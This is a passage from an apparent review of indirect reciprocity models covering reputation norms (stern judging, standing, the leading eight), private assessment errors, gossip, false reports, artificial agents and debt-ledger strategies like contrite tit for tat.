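| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The bottom row shows whether withholding help from a bad recipient counts as justified retaliation. It does under simple standing and stern judging, which differ only in the reputation they assign to donors who help a bad recipient.

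### One refusal and what follows

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cem and Dia all start with good labels, everyone sees every act, and b = 3 and c = 1 as before. Ana refuses to help Ben for no reason, so she gets a bad label under all four norms. Cem then refuses to help Ana. Dia looks up Ana's label, sees that it is bad, and judges Cem. His label becomes bad under image scoring and shunning but stays good under simple standing and stern judging.

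In the next round Dia can help Cem, and in the round after that Ben can help Dia. Both donors help agents labelled good and refuse those labelled bad. Under simple standing and stern judging, Dia helps Cem, Ben helps Dia, and the group gains 4 units. Ana is still the only agent labelled bad, and she can recover by helping any of the others. Under image scoring and shunning, Dia refuses Cem and is labelled bad, and then Ben refuses Dia and is labelled bad. All four agents, including Ana's victim, now have bad labels because of one unprovoked refusal.

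Under image scoring, any of the four can still earn a good label by breaking the pattern and helping. Under shunning, helping a bad recipient also earns a bad label, so none of them can earn a good one until an observer makes a mistake or a good stranger arrives.

Dia did not need to know what Ana had done, because Ana's label already recorded the verdict on her. But the verdict on Cem depends on that label being right. If Ben had been bad at the start, Ana's refusal would have been justified under simple standing and stern judging. She would have kept her good label, and Cem would have lost his for the same refusal of Ana.

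A large population behaves in much the same way. Suppose everyone is a discriminator and observers reverse 5% of verdicts. Under simple standing and stern judging, discriminators deserve a good label whomever they meet, so 95% of agents are good at any time. Under image scoring and shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a good label only by mistake. The share of good agents, h, therefore settles where h = 0.95h + 0.05(1 − h), which gives one half. Other error rates give the same share, but it falls further if some attempts to help fail. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021) likewise notes that neither image scoring nor shunning can generally support cooperation rates above 50% in the standard public model.

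### The leading eight

Second-order norms are a small fraction of the possible norms. *How should we define goodness?* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2004) examined all third-order norms with two labels. Each of the eight combinations of donor label, recipient label and act can lead to a good or bad verdict, which gives 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign reputations. A donor's strategy specifies whether to help in each of the four pairings of labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 4,096 pairs of reputation rule and strategy for ones in which rare deviants earn less than everyone else and cooperation stays high despite occasional errors. Eight pairs passed, and they are known as the leading eight.

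Glynatsi and colleagues reduce the stability test to a single comparison: a donor should help only if the resulting improvement in its label is worth more than c. In the example, a good label is worth b = 3, so helping a good recipient brings a net gain under all four norms. Helping a bad recipient also brings a net gain under image scoring. Under simple standing it brings a net loss of 1, because the donor would have been labelled good anyway. Under stern judging the loss is 4, because the donor also gives up its good label. Shunning passes the test too, since helping a bad recipient brings a loss of 1, but it fails the requirement of high cooperation because half the population is bad.

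Five of the eight verdicts are the same in all of the leading eight:

- A donor who helps a good recipient is good, whatever the donor's previous label (two verdicts).
- A donor who refuses a good recipient is bad, whatever the donor's previous label (two verdicts).
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

A later paper, *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006), described the successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Ana's case illustrates all four. Good agents help each other, and they can refuse to help Ana without losing their good names. She can make amends by helping one of them, and they then help her again.

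The other three verdicts can be either good or bad, and their 2³ combinations are exactly the eight norms.

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
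| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

As the last column shows, under L3 to L6 a bad agent can regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad agent. A defector who refuses everyone will therefore sometimes be rated good, because some of the recipients are bad. Under the other four norms, a refusal counts as justified only if the agent refusing is already in good standing.

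A norm can pass the stability test and still conflict with ordinary ideas of fairness. Glynatsi and colleagues also describe a "secondary sixteen", which sustain full cooperation when errors are rare and b is more than 2c. Under these norms, a bad agent regains its good name by refusing to help a good one. Cooperation survives because nearly everyone is good nearly all the time, so this rule seldom applies. The benefit b has to exceed 2c because a good agent gives up c to help others while a bad one doesn't, which reduces the value of a good name from b to b − c.

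### Is it wrong to help a bad agent?

If Cem had helped Ana instead of refusing her, he would still be good under simple standing, but under stern judging he would be bad, Dia would refuse him, and helping Ana would have lowered his payoff by 4 units.

The argument for such severity is that unconditional helpers make a population vulnerable to defectors as they spread. Under stern judging, they lose their good reputations whenever they help a defector, so they have little chance to spread.

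In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) tested whether competition between groups would favour this norm. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 agents, each tribe with its own third-order norm. Within a tribe, agents copied strategies that earned high payoffs. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict. The one with the higher average payoff usually won, and the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. After 9,000 generations the tribes had converged on stern judging, and they did so under several rules for deciding conflicts. Pacheco and colleagues attribute the norm's success to its clarity, since every encounter offers one good move and one bad move, and any agent can regain a good reputation in a single step.

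Errors in that simulation affected only one act and one verdict in a thousand, so an agent with a bad label had almost always earned it, and observers seldom condemned a donor for helping someone who had done nothing wrong. Stern judging's advantage over simple standing also depends on the measure. Glynatsi and colleagues calculated a b/c threshold that applies to both norms, because the binding condition concerns help for good recipients, whom both norms treat alike. They suggest that stern judging does better in evolutionary simulations because deviants lose more under it. Staying (L7) remained stable over the widest range of errors.

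Under staying, a donor's label does not change when the recipient is bad. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, produced the same pattern of labels by having observers abstain from judging such encounters. They compared this rule with the four norms in the first table by asking what share of the population must be discriminators to displace defectors. The share is at least c/b under the four norms, or one third in the example, but a tiny share is enough when observers abstain and wrong verdicts are rare.

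The difference comes from the labels defectors acquire. When nearly everyone defects, an agent under simple standing or stern judging becomes good by refusing a bad recipient and bad by refusing a good one. About half the defectors are therefore good at any moment, and the few discriminators keep losing payoff by helping them. Under image scoring and shunning, the discriminators turn bad because they refuse so many bad recipients. If observers abstain, the defectors stay bad and the discriminators stay good, so the discriminators can find and help each other. This partly solves the problem of starting cooperation, although Sasaki and colleagues assume all agents share the same labels.

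The three Japanese scenario experiments also show how people judge help for a bad agent. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In another, a neighbour asks for personal advice, and the third describes a giving game between anonymous players. Participants rated the donor on three five-point questions, so total scores ran from 3 to 15, with 9 as the midpoint. The regression estimates in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* imply these median scores:

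| What the donor does | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Participants rated helping a bad recipient almost as highly as helping a good one, which is evidence against their using stern judging. Their ratings of refusing to help a bad recipient formed a single central peak, so the neutral average did not come from a mix of approval and disapproval.

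If a neutral score means that the observer leaves the donor's label as it was, the participants were following L1, or standing, under which helping a bad agent earns the donor a good label and refusing to help one leaves the label unchanged. Their norm would then be one of the leading eight after all. But the experiments can't show whether participants chose to withhold judgement or didn't know what to think. Participants also rated fictional donors and had nothing to lose.

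Alternatively, people may use "neutral" as a third label. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, searched more than thirty billion possible norms that use good, neutral and bad labels. They found four rules that the successful norms satisfy, with the behaviour of the leading eight as a special case. A third label therefore does not in itself prevent stable cooperation.

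### Should the norm approve costly punishment?

A donor loses nothing by refusing to help, so the norm only needs to avoid penalising refusal. Costly punishment needs more support from the norm, because an agent that punishes gives up α when it could refuse and lose nothing. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that agents will punish bad recipients only if the norm gives a donor a bad reputation for refusing to help anyone, even a bad recipient. Under such a norm, Cem would lose his good reputation if he merely refused to help Ana. To keep it, he would have to give up α to harm her.

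This arrangement can be stable. In the example from their paper (b = 2, c = 1, α = 1/2, β = 2), a good name is worth the help gained plus the punishment avoided, b + β = 4. Agents will therefore help and punish as the norm requires if q, the accuracy of labels, is above 1/4.

Punishment gives the population its highest payoff only when q is between 3/7 and 1/2, because payoffs depend on how many agents are bad. When everyone follows the norm, bad labels come only from wrong verdicts, and the share of good agents is (1 + q)/2. Each meeting with a good recipient adds b − c = 1 to total payoffs. Each meeting with a bad recipient adds nothing if the donor refuses, but subtracts α + β = 2.5 if the donor punishes.

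At q = 0.6, 80% of agents are good. Refusal yields an average of 0.8 per meeting, and punishment yields 0.8 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.3. At q = 0.45, refusal no longer deters defection, and punishment yields about 0.04, barely more than the zero agents would get if everyone always defected.

A norm can also permit punishment without requiring it. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that norms that support refusing to help bad agents work equally well whether or not punishing those agents earns a good reputation, since self-interested agents will choose to refuse anyway because refusing doesn't lower their payoff. But if punishing lowers a donor's payoff less than helping does, punishing a good agent must lead to a bad reputation. Otherwise, donors could keep their good reputations by punishing good partners instead of helping them.

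In another simulation, agents could move between a group whose norm supported refusal and one whose norm supported punishment, and they soon gathered in the group with the higher payoffs. The narrow range is therefore a result about which arrangement yields the highest payoffs, and a population that cannot compare itself with others may stay with punishment for a long time.

Punishment plays a somewhat larger role in experiments with people. Milinski reports that when players can both build reputations and punish at a cost, they punish much less and direct the remaining punishment at free-riders. The combination made cooperation more efficient, and players preferred it when they had a choice. The model has only one grade of bad agent and a fixed response to it, so it cannot represent players who reserve punishment for the worst cases.

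*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports on four rural Colombian communities. In three of them, residents were clearly more likely to pay to reduce the money held by people with a reputation for selfishness. Residents were more likely to take such people's money for themselves only in the fourth. Most of these residents, then, seem to have treated a neighbour's bad reputation as a reason to punish the neighbour, but not as a justification for personal gain.

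### Groups with one bad member

Cem can refuse Ana in a donation game without anyone else losing anything, but he can't single her out in a public goods game. There, each of n members contributes either 1 unit or nothing to a common pool. The total is multiplied by R and split equally among all n members, including those who contributed nothing.

Suppose Ana, who is bad, is in a group with Ben and Cem, who are good, and R = 2. Each unit contributed returns 2/3 of a unit to every member. If Ben and Cem both withhold their contributions, Ana loses 4/3, whatever she does. Ben and Cem each keep 1 unit but lose 4/3, so each is 1/3 worse off. In a group of ten with R = 5, if all nine good members withhold, the bad member loses 4.5 units and the good members lose 3.5 each, or 31.5 in total.

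Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, nevertheless found that stable cooperation in small groups depends on this kind of withdrawal. They extended the search for stable norms to three-player groups, again with shared good and bad labels. With 2% error rates, they found 656 stable cooperative combinations of norm and strategy at R = 2, but only 128 at R = 1.1. All 128 followed the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". A member must contribute if both others are good, and a good member withholds if exactly one of the others is bad. Five verdicts are fixed, as in the leading eight, and the other seven are free, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. Four-player groups showed a similar pattern.

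Stopping contributions because of one bad member is less excessive than it may seem. When nearly everyone is good, a bad agent is almost always the only one in its group, so a norm that allowed members to stop only when there were two bad agents would hardly ever penalise anyone. If 5% of the population is bad, a member of a three-player group has exactly one bad partner 9.5% of the time and two only 0.25% of the time.

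The payoffs also show why the rule works when R is small. An agent that withholds from a good group saves 1 − R/n. If the others then withhold from it once, it loses (n − 1)R/n. The loss exceeds the saving whenever R is above 1, which is also the condition for contributions to benefit the group. Errors reduce the margin slightly, and at R = 1.02 only 24 of the 128 combinations were still stable.

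In an earlier model, by contrast, cooperation did best when the threshold for judging partners was moderate. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, put agents into groups of ten and had them judge their partners collectively, counting a group as good if at least a share λ of its members was good. One of the leading eight norms then competed with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. All eight could sustain cooperation in a social dilemma. But when λ was low, defectors went unpunished because their groups still counted as good, and when it was high, agents who had withheld contributions for a good reason were more likely to be punished by mistake.

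Strictness matters much more in a group of ten than in a group of three. If each agent is good with probability 0.9, a member's nine partners are all good only 39% of the time, while at least five of them are good more than 99.9% of the time. In the 2025 model, each agent also has its own list of labels, with 5% of acts misread, so agents can disagree about whether a group deserves help. In the 2026 model, labels are public, so this disagreement doesn't arise. These differences probably explain why a single bad member should halt cooperation in one model and not in the other.

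The 2025 model also shows that defectors can earn good labels when a norm treats a bad agent's refusal to cooperate with other bad agents as justified. Wei and colleagues filled a population with equal shares of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and followers of one leading norm. At λ = 0.9 almost every group counted as bad, so the defectors' refusals looked justified. Under L3 to L6, followers of the norm gave good labels to more than 70% of the defectors. L1, L2, L7 and L8, which don't treat such refusals by bad agents as justified, could sustain cooperation at the best threshold even when contributors got back less than half of each unit they put in.

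Strict norms can also make it hard to recover from a bad period. When agents meet one partner at a time and labels are public, the share of good agents always returns to the same level. Wei and colleagues found that 12 of the 128 three-player combinations have a second resting point, at which almost all agents are bad. Under the strictest of these combinations, a bad agent can regain a good label only in a group where both partners are good. If only 20% of the population is good, that happens in 4% of groups, which is too rare to offset new bad labels. Once the share of good agents falls below a tipping point between the two resting points, it keeps falling, even though the norm and strategies have not changed.

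This second resting point appeared when observers wrongly assigned bad labels 5% of the time and good labels only 0.01% of the time, but not when the two error rates were closer. Mistaken good labels protect some defectors. They also help agents recover when almost everyone is labelled bad, because an agent can regain a good label by helping someone who has one.

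## What happens when observers disagree about who is good?

Cem could refuse Ana without losing his good reputation because everyone saw the same label for her. If each agent keeps a private list, one misread act can make the same refusal look justified to Cem and wrongful to everyone else. The others then refuse Cem, which he sees as unjustified, and the disagreement spreads. Pires and Santos (2025) call this the "punishment dilemma" in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*.

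### One misread act

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cem and Dia follow stern judging, watch every act, and each keep a list that starts with everyone labelled good. Ana helps Ben, but Cem thinks he saw her refuse.

| Event | Whom Cem thinks bad | Whom the others think bad | Chance that all four agree again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cem misreads Ana's act | Ana | Nobody | 3/4 |
| Cem refuses Ana | Ana | Cem | 1/2 |
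| Dia refuses Cem | Ana and Dia | Cem | 1/4 |
| Ben refuses Cem | Ana, Ben and Dia | Cem | 0 |

Cem refuses to help Ana because he thinks she is bad and the norm requires him to refuse bad agents, so he still considers himself good. The other three saw him refuse a good agent, so they mark him as bad. When Dia refuses Cem, Ana and Ben approve, but Cem thinks she has refused a good agent. Ben then refuses Cem too, so Cem now considers the other three bad, and they consider him bad. Under stern judging, helping a bad agent is bad, so whenever Dia helps Ben after that, Cem judges her bad again, and she can't regain her good name with him. All four have followed the norm exactly, and the only error was Cem's misreading.

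Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, worked out how a population recovers from a single disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. The last column of the table comes from their transition probabilities. Agreement returns at once if Ana is the next donor, because Cem then sees her help somebody and marks her as good again. But the disagreement can spread even if nobody refuses to help. If Dia helps Ana first, Cem marks Dia as bad for helping someone Cem considers bad.

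In a population of N agents, stern judging (L6) and judging (L8) recover with probability 1 − 1/N. For 50 agents that is 98%, but recovery takes about 175 rounds on average, with one donor acting per round. L4 and staying (L7) can also end in a complete split, but the chance is below one in 180,000 in a group of ten. The other four norms always recover because they label a bad donor good for helping a bad recipient. Under those norms, Cem would change his mind about Dia as soon as he saw her help Ben.

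### The leading eight with private lists

In a noisy population, new mistakes arrive long before the old ones clear. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 50 agents in which each bystander saw an act with probability 90% and each observer misread it with probability 5%, which amounts to more than two misreadings per round. With b = 5 and c = 1, agents tended to imitate others who earned more. They could choose one of the leading eight norms, unconditional help or unconditional defection. The simulations show how much of the time the population spent on each:

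| Norm available | Norm | Unconditional defection | Unconditional help |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 30% | 66% | 4% |
| L2, consistent standing | 89% | 11% | under 1% |
| L3, simple standing | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |
| L4 | under 1% | nearly 100% | under 1% |
| L5 | under 1% | nearly 100% | under 1% |
| L6, stern judging | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| L7, staying | 24% | 70% | 6% |
| L8, judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |

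L3 and L5 always recover from a single disagreement, yet they do almost as badly as stern judging. Like L4 and L6, they let defectors earn good reputations by refusing to help each other. When defectors made up a third of the population, followers of these four norms rated between 31% and 50% of them as good. Once defection has taken over, the few discriminators can't tell whom to help. Followers of judging, by contrast, eventually consider everyone bad and never cooperate, so that norm's 50% share is not a success.

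A short calculation shows why stern judging fails. Let g be the share of good labels in a population of discriminators, and suppose for simplicity that agents' lists are independent of each other. A donor and an observer then hold the same opinion of a recipient with probability g² + (1 − g)². The observer approves if they agree and the observer reads the act correctly, or if they disagree and the observer misreads it. With error rate ε, the share of good labels settles where

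g = (1 − ε)[g² + (1 − g)²] + 2εg(1 − g).

For any error rate above zero and below one half, the only solution is g = 1/2. A lone defector also gets a good label half the time, so a label contains no information about who helps.

Consistent standing is the only norm that competes well with defectors, but its followers still often refuse to help each other. Cooperation in the simulations rarely rose above 65%. Even when all agents used the norm and saw every act, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. A larger benefit from help doesn't fix this, because unconditional helpers then displace the norm. Under the Staying norm, if everyone starts with a bad label, nobody can earn a good one, because a bad donor must help a good recipient to do so.

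### Graded scores

With only two labels, one misread act can change an agent's label from good to bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* simulates observers who instead give every agent a score from −5 to +5. An approved act adds a point, a condemned act subtracts one, and anyone at zero or above counts as good. If Cem had scored Ana at +3, his misreading would lower her score to +2, so he would still help her and the others would have no reason to turn against him.

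At the same 5% error rate, L1, L2 and L7 each prevailed in the population more than 80% of the time, and cooperation reached almost 90%. At 10% error, cooperation under these norms was still about 85%. Judging's followers no longer condemned each other automatically, so it recovered too, though less fully. L3 to L6 still lost to defectors. Finer scores correct errors, but under these four norms a defector earns credit for refusing to help other defectors even when nobody makes an error. The paper therefore adds a requirement to those that define the leading eight: a norm must not give a bad agent credit for refusing to help another bad agent.

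Scores that protect an agent's reputation after mistakes also protect it after real offences. An agent at +5 can refuse six good partners in front of an observer before that observer stops helping it. For this reason, cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of grades. Consistent standing did worse with three grades than with two, and its share of the time fell from 89% to 46%. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds a similar drawback when reputations vary continuously. If a reputation responds only weakly to each new act, cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost to be stable.

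In the simulations, all observers also use the same scale and threshold. If Cem stopped helping at +3 while Dia stopped at zero, they could agree on Ana's score and still disagree about whether refusing her was justified.

### Generosity in judging and in acting

If private errors produce too many bad labels, observers could occasionally label an agent good when the norm prescribes a bad label. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this with occasionally helping an agent they still consider bad. Other agents can see the help but not the label.

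In mixed populations with 5% errors and no generosity, followers of standing (L1) thought each other bad 11.6% of the time. That is more than twice the error rate, so most of the excess came from disagreements that earlier errors had set off. The simulations then added 5% generosity of each kind:

| | Followers think each other bad | Followers think defectors good |
|---|---|---|
| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
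| Generous judging | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Generous acting | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judging made the labels less accurate in both directions. Suppose Ben privately forgives a defector whom Dia still considers bad. When Dia refuses the defector, Ben thinks she has wronged a good agent and marks her as bad. His forgiveness creates a new disagreement, just as a misreading would. In simulations without errors, 5% generosity in judging made followers think each other bad 4.1% of the time.

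Generous acting avoids this because everyone can see the help and judge it, but some of the help goes to defectors. When agents could change strategies in the simulations with the standing norm, generous acting raised the share of time spent on defection from 65.8% to 67.0%, while generous judging raised it to 78.6%. Only the staying norm benefited from generous acting. Its share rose from about 24% to 27%, and the best rate of such help was around 8%. Generosity works better in direct reciprocity, where helping a past defector lowers the helper's payoff by c but can't damage the helper's reputation with third parties. In indirect reciprocity it can, because several of the leading eight norms condemn such help.

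### Judging from the donor's point of view

Ben could have avoided condemning Cem by asking whether Cem thought Ana was bad. An observer who takes the donor's point of view judges the act by the donor's opinion of the recipient rather than their own. *Quantitative assessment* lists this kind of empathy among the repairs theorists have proposed for higher-order norms.

Under stern judging with full empathy, observers always judge a discriminator's act by the opinion the discriminator acted on, so only misreadings produce bad labels. At a 5% error rate, the equation gives 95% good labels, compared with half when observers use their own opinions. If observers take the donor's view half the time, the share is about 81%.

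Empathy protects honest agents from each other's mistakes, but it requires observers to know what the donor believes. They can't see Cem's list, and a donor who simply wanted to save c could claim to have thought the recipient bad. The unconditional defectors in Hilbe and colleagues' model regard everyone as bad, so a fully empathetic observer who judged them by that opinion would approve of all their refusals.

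### Gossip that aligns opinions

Agents can also compare lists before acting on them. Hilbe and colleagues point to experiments in which gossip changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour even though they had all witnessed the same acts. If Ben and Dia both tell Cem that Ana helped, he can correct his list before he meets her.

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) examines how far gossip should travel among reinforcement learners. Each agent had private opinions of the others, between −1 and +1. At every step, an agent replaced its opinion of each other agent with the average opinion held by everyone within a set distance. A distance of zero meant no gossip, and an unlimited distance meant that everyone pooled their opinions. Suppose Cem misread Ana's act and had her at −1, while Ben and Dia had her at +1. Pooling would give all three an opinion of +1/3. If Ben had misread the act too, pooling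 would give all three −1/3, so they would agree on a mistaken opinion and Dia would lose the only correct one.

In the first game, 15 agents split at random into groups of five each round and played a prisoner's dilemma. Those without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. How far gossip spread made little difference, probably because each agent watched four others every round and had soon observed most of the population first-hand.

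How far gossip spread mattered more in Harvest, a version of the simulated orchard with the removal beam, where ten agents saw only their surroundings. Without reputations, agents stripped the trees, and the average return fell to about 50 apples. Every reputation system raised it above 110. Unlimited gossip produced the highest return, the most sustainable harvesting and the most accurate punishment, meaning the largest share of beams fired at agents with negative reputations. It also produced the least equal returns. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation everywhere is removed repeatedly and has little chance to repair it. Local gossip kept most of the gains in sustainability without this loss of equality.

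These results are weaker evidence about private disagreement than they first appear. Agents received a bonus equal to their own reputation, from −1 to +1 per step, while defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gained them 1. The bonus could therefore make cooperation worthwhile even if no partner ever responded to a bad reputation. It also depended on the whole population's average opinion, including in the runs without gossip. Observers decided whether a beam was wrongful by looking up the target's population-wide reputation, so two observers could not disagree about whether the target deserved it, and the punishment dilemma could not arise.

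Gossip also requires agents to understand each other's signals. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), cooperation among language-model agents fell sharply when they exchanged one-bit signals without an agreed meaning.

### False reports

Wu assumes that agents report their opinions truthfully. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives each agent a rule for when to help and a gossip policy, which is a rule for choosing which signal to send about a donor. In this model, a lie is a signal that doesn't match what the sender saw. Earlier simulations let players fake their own reputations or misrepresent other players'. According to Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, players in those simulations tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. Ignoring it protects them from lies but leaves them with only their own experience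 to rely on.

How much false information cooperation can survive depends heavily on whether all observers receive the same information. Suppose false reports reverse a public verdict at random with probability μ, and there are no other errors. Glynatsi and colleagues' condition for simple standing and stern judging to be stable then becomes b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ). With b/c = 5, both norms remain stable as long as fewer than 40% of verdicts are false, although many innocent agents would go without help. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, with the same b/c, neither norm survived when observers independently misread 5% of acts.

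Real liars choose their targets and repeat their lies. Suppose Ana is one of ten agents who pool their opinions as in Wu's model. One agent always reports −1 about her, and the other eight start at +1. Each round of averaging closes one ninth of the gap between the honest agents' opinion and the liar's. After six rounds, the honest agents' opinion of Ana is negative, unless somebody has since seen her do something good. A persistent liar therefore does the most damage to agents whom others seldom see.

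### A shared public judge

A population can rule out disagreement by adopting the verdicts of a single judge. Cem's misreading would then matter only if Cem were the judge. In that case, everyone would refuse to help Ana and approve of others' refusals until she next helped somebody and regained her good name. The population would not split, but Ana would lose payoff through no fault of her own, and nobody would still have a correct record of what she did. Whoever controls the judge can also decide who receives help.

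A single observer who judges for everybody still needs a norm. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, searched for norms that work in many different games with such an observer. They evaluated all 1,048,576 pairings of a strategy with a norm that can use both players' labels and acts. The games included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts (where each player does best by matching the other) and snowdrift games (where cooperating is the best response to a defector).

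With 2% error rates, a cluster of 1,024 pairings of a strategy with a norm was far more stable than the rest and highly cooperative. In each pairing, agents in good standing cooperate with the good and defect against the bad. The norm is also "consistent", meaning that when an agent's partner follows the strategy, the agent is labelled good if and only if it acts as the strategy prescribes. Among the leading eight, only consistent standing and stern judging meet this condition. Under standing, for example, a good agent is supposed to refuse to help a bad one, but it is also labelled good if it helps. Unconditional helpers can therefore invade in stag hunts.

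When two bad agents meet, they should defect under stern judging but cooperate and make amends under consistent standing. Take a snowdrift game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 2 and a lone defector 3.5. Under stern judging, a bad agent who defects gets 0 now and 3 in the next round, after regaining its good reputation. If it cooperates instead, it gets 2 in each round, so it earns more by breaking the norm, 4 rather than 3. Under consistent standing, a bad agent gets 3 in each round by cooperating, for a total of 6, but only 5.5 by defecting, with 3.5 now and 2 in the next round. Peña and colleagues proved that, when errors are very rare, the highly cooperative pairings that remain stable in every game they considered are exactly the 256 that combine a consistent norm with this readiness to make amends.

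Under some of the other consistent pairings, a bad agent regains its good name by defecting against everyone. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures. These pairings are stable in snowdrift games and stag hunts, but in the donation game they are stable only when b is more than 2c.

Consistent standing was also the most successful norm in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations with private lists. But stern judging, which is just as consistent, was the least successful, so consistency does not protect against private errors. Peña and colleagues leave private assessment to future work.

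### Artificial agents among people

Full agreement may not be necessary if everyone agrees about at least one partner. Pires and Santos modelled a population with private lists in which each agent sometimes meets an artificial agent instead of another member. The members represent people and change strategy by imitation, while the artificial agent's strategy is fixed. Copies of the artificial agent share one list, so they never disagree with each other. Observers judge the artificial agent only by its acts, an assumption based on experiments in which people judged machines by what they did and other people by what they intended.

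Pires and Santos found that a small share of interactions with the artificial agent could promote cooperation under most of the norms they studied. These interactions also made cooperators and defectors easier to tell apart. If the artificial agent helps everyone, for example, nearly all observers consider it good, so they also agree that refusing to help it is wrong. Discriminators usually help it and defectors never do, which gives observers evidence that doesn't depend on their disagreements about each other.

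We can calculate the effect for stern judging, where labels are otherwise random. Suppose 5% of verdicts are wrong and everyone except one defector is a discriminator.

| Share of interactions with the artificial agent | Discriminators rated good | Defector rated good | b/c needed to deter defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | No ratio is enough |
| 10% | 54% | 43% | About 5.8 |
| 30% | 63% | 30% | About 3.1 |

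A few meetings with the artificial agent make labels informative again, but under this norm they deter defection only when help is very valuable. An artificial agent that helps everyone also helps defectors, and somebody has to bear that loss. Pires and Santos did no experiments with people. Their result depends on people judging the artificial agent more simply than they judge each other, and it would weaken if people began to disagree about the agent's motives too.

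## How does a debt ledger decide when to retaliate and when to stop?

Cem and the others fell out because each kept a private judgment of everyone else. A debt records something narrower, which is how much one agent owes a particular creditor. Harm raises the debt, and repayment or a penalty lowers it. The creditor retaliates when the debt passes some level and stops when it is cleared. Most research on such ledgers concerns direct reciprocity, in which each creditor collects its own debts.

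### How one mistake echoes

Suppose Ana and Ben play the donation game with each other every round, each as both donor and recipient. With b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 2 a round when both help. In round 2, Ana tries to help but fails. The table shows what happens next if both play tit for tat or if both play a variant called contrite tit for tat.

| Round | Ana, tit for tat | Ben, tit for tat | Ana, contrite | Ben, contrite |
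|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 2 | Fails to help | Helps | Fails to help | Helps |
| 3 | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |
| 4 | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 5 | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Helps |

Under tit for tat, Ben refuses in round 3 because Ana didn't help in round 2, and Ana refuses in round 4 because Ben refused in round 3. They keep alternating refusals indefinitely, so each now averages 1 a round instead of 2. If Ana later tries to help and fails in a round when Ben is refusing, neither has helped, so neither ever tries again.

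Contrite tit for tat adds a record of who is in the wrong. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes players who base their decisions on both players' standings. As under the standing norm, a player loses good standing only by refusing without justification, and regains it by helping. A player refuses only when its own standing is good and its partner's is bad. Ana therefore helps in round 3 even though Ben is refusing her, and she doesn't hold his refusal against him. His one refusal clears her debt for the gift she missed.

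Boerlijst and colleagues found that the strategy invades populations of defectors as well as tit for tat does and copes much better with execution errors, but is vulnerable to perception errors. Suppose Ana helped in round 2 but Ben thought she had refused. He refuses her in round 3, believing he is collecting a debt. Ana knows of no debt, so she thinks Ben has wronged her and refuses him in round 4. Ben thought the matter was settled, so he sees her refusal as a new offence. They are again retaliating in turn, each sure that the other started it.

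*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares contrition with two other remedies for noise, generosity (sometimes forgiving a defection) and Pavlov (switching moves after a low payoff). Generous tit for tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit for tat restored cooperation faster against players who had.

Contrition also requires both players to know the standings. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) offers a rule that doesn't need this information. The rule combines tit for tat with anti-tit-for-tat, which plays the opposite of the partner's last move, to correct execution errors without exposing the player to repeated exploitation. It too assumes that nobody misperceives the payoffs.

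### Adding up a partner's gains

In a simulated world where defection takes many steps, a ledger needs to score each move. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) does this with an algorithm called approximate Markov tit for tat, which adds whatever the partner gained by not cooperating to the partner's debt.

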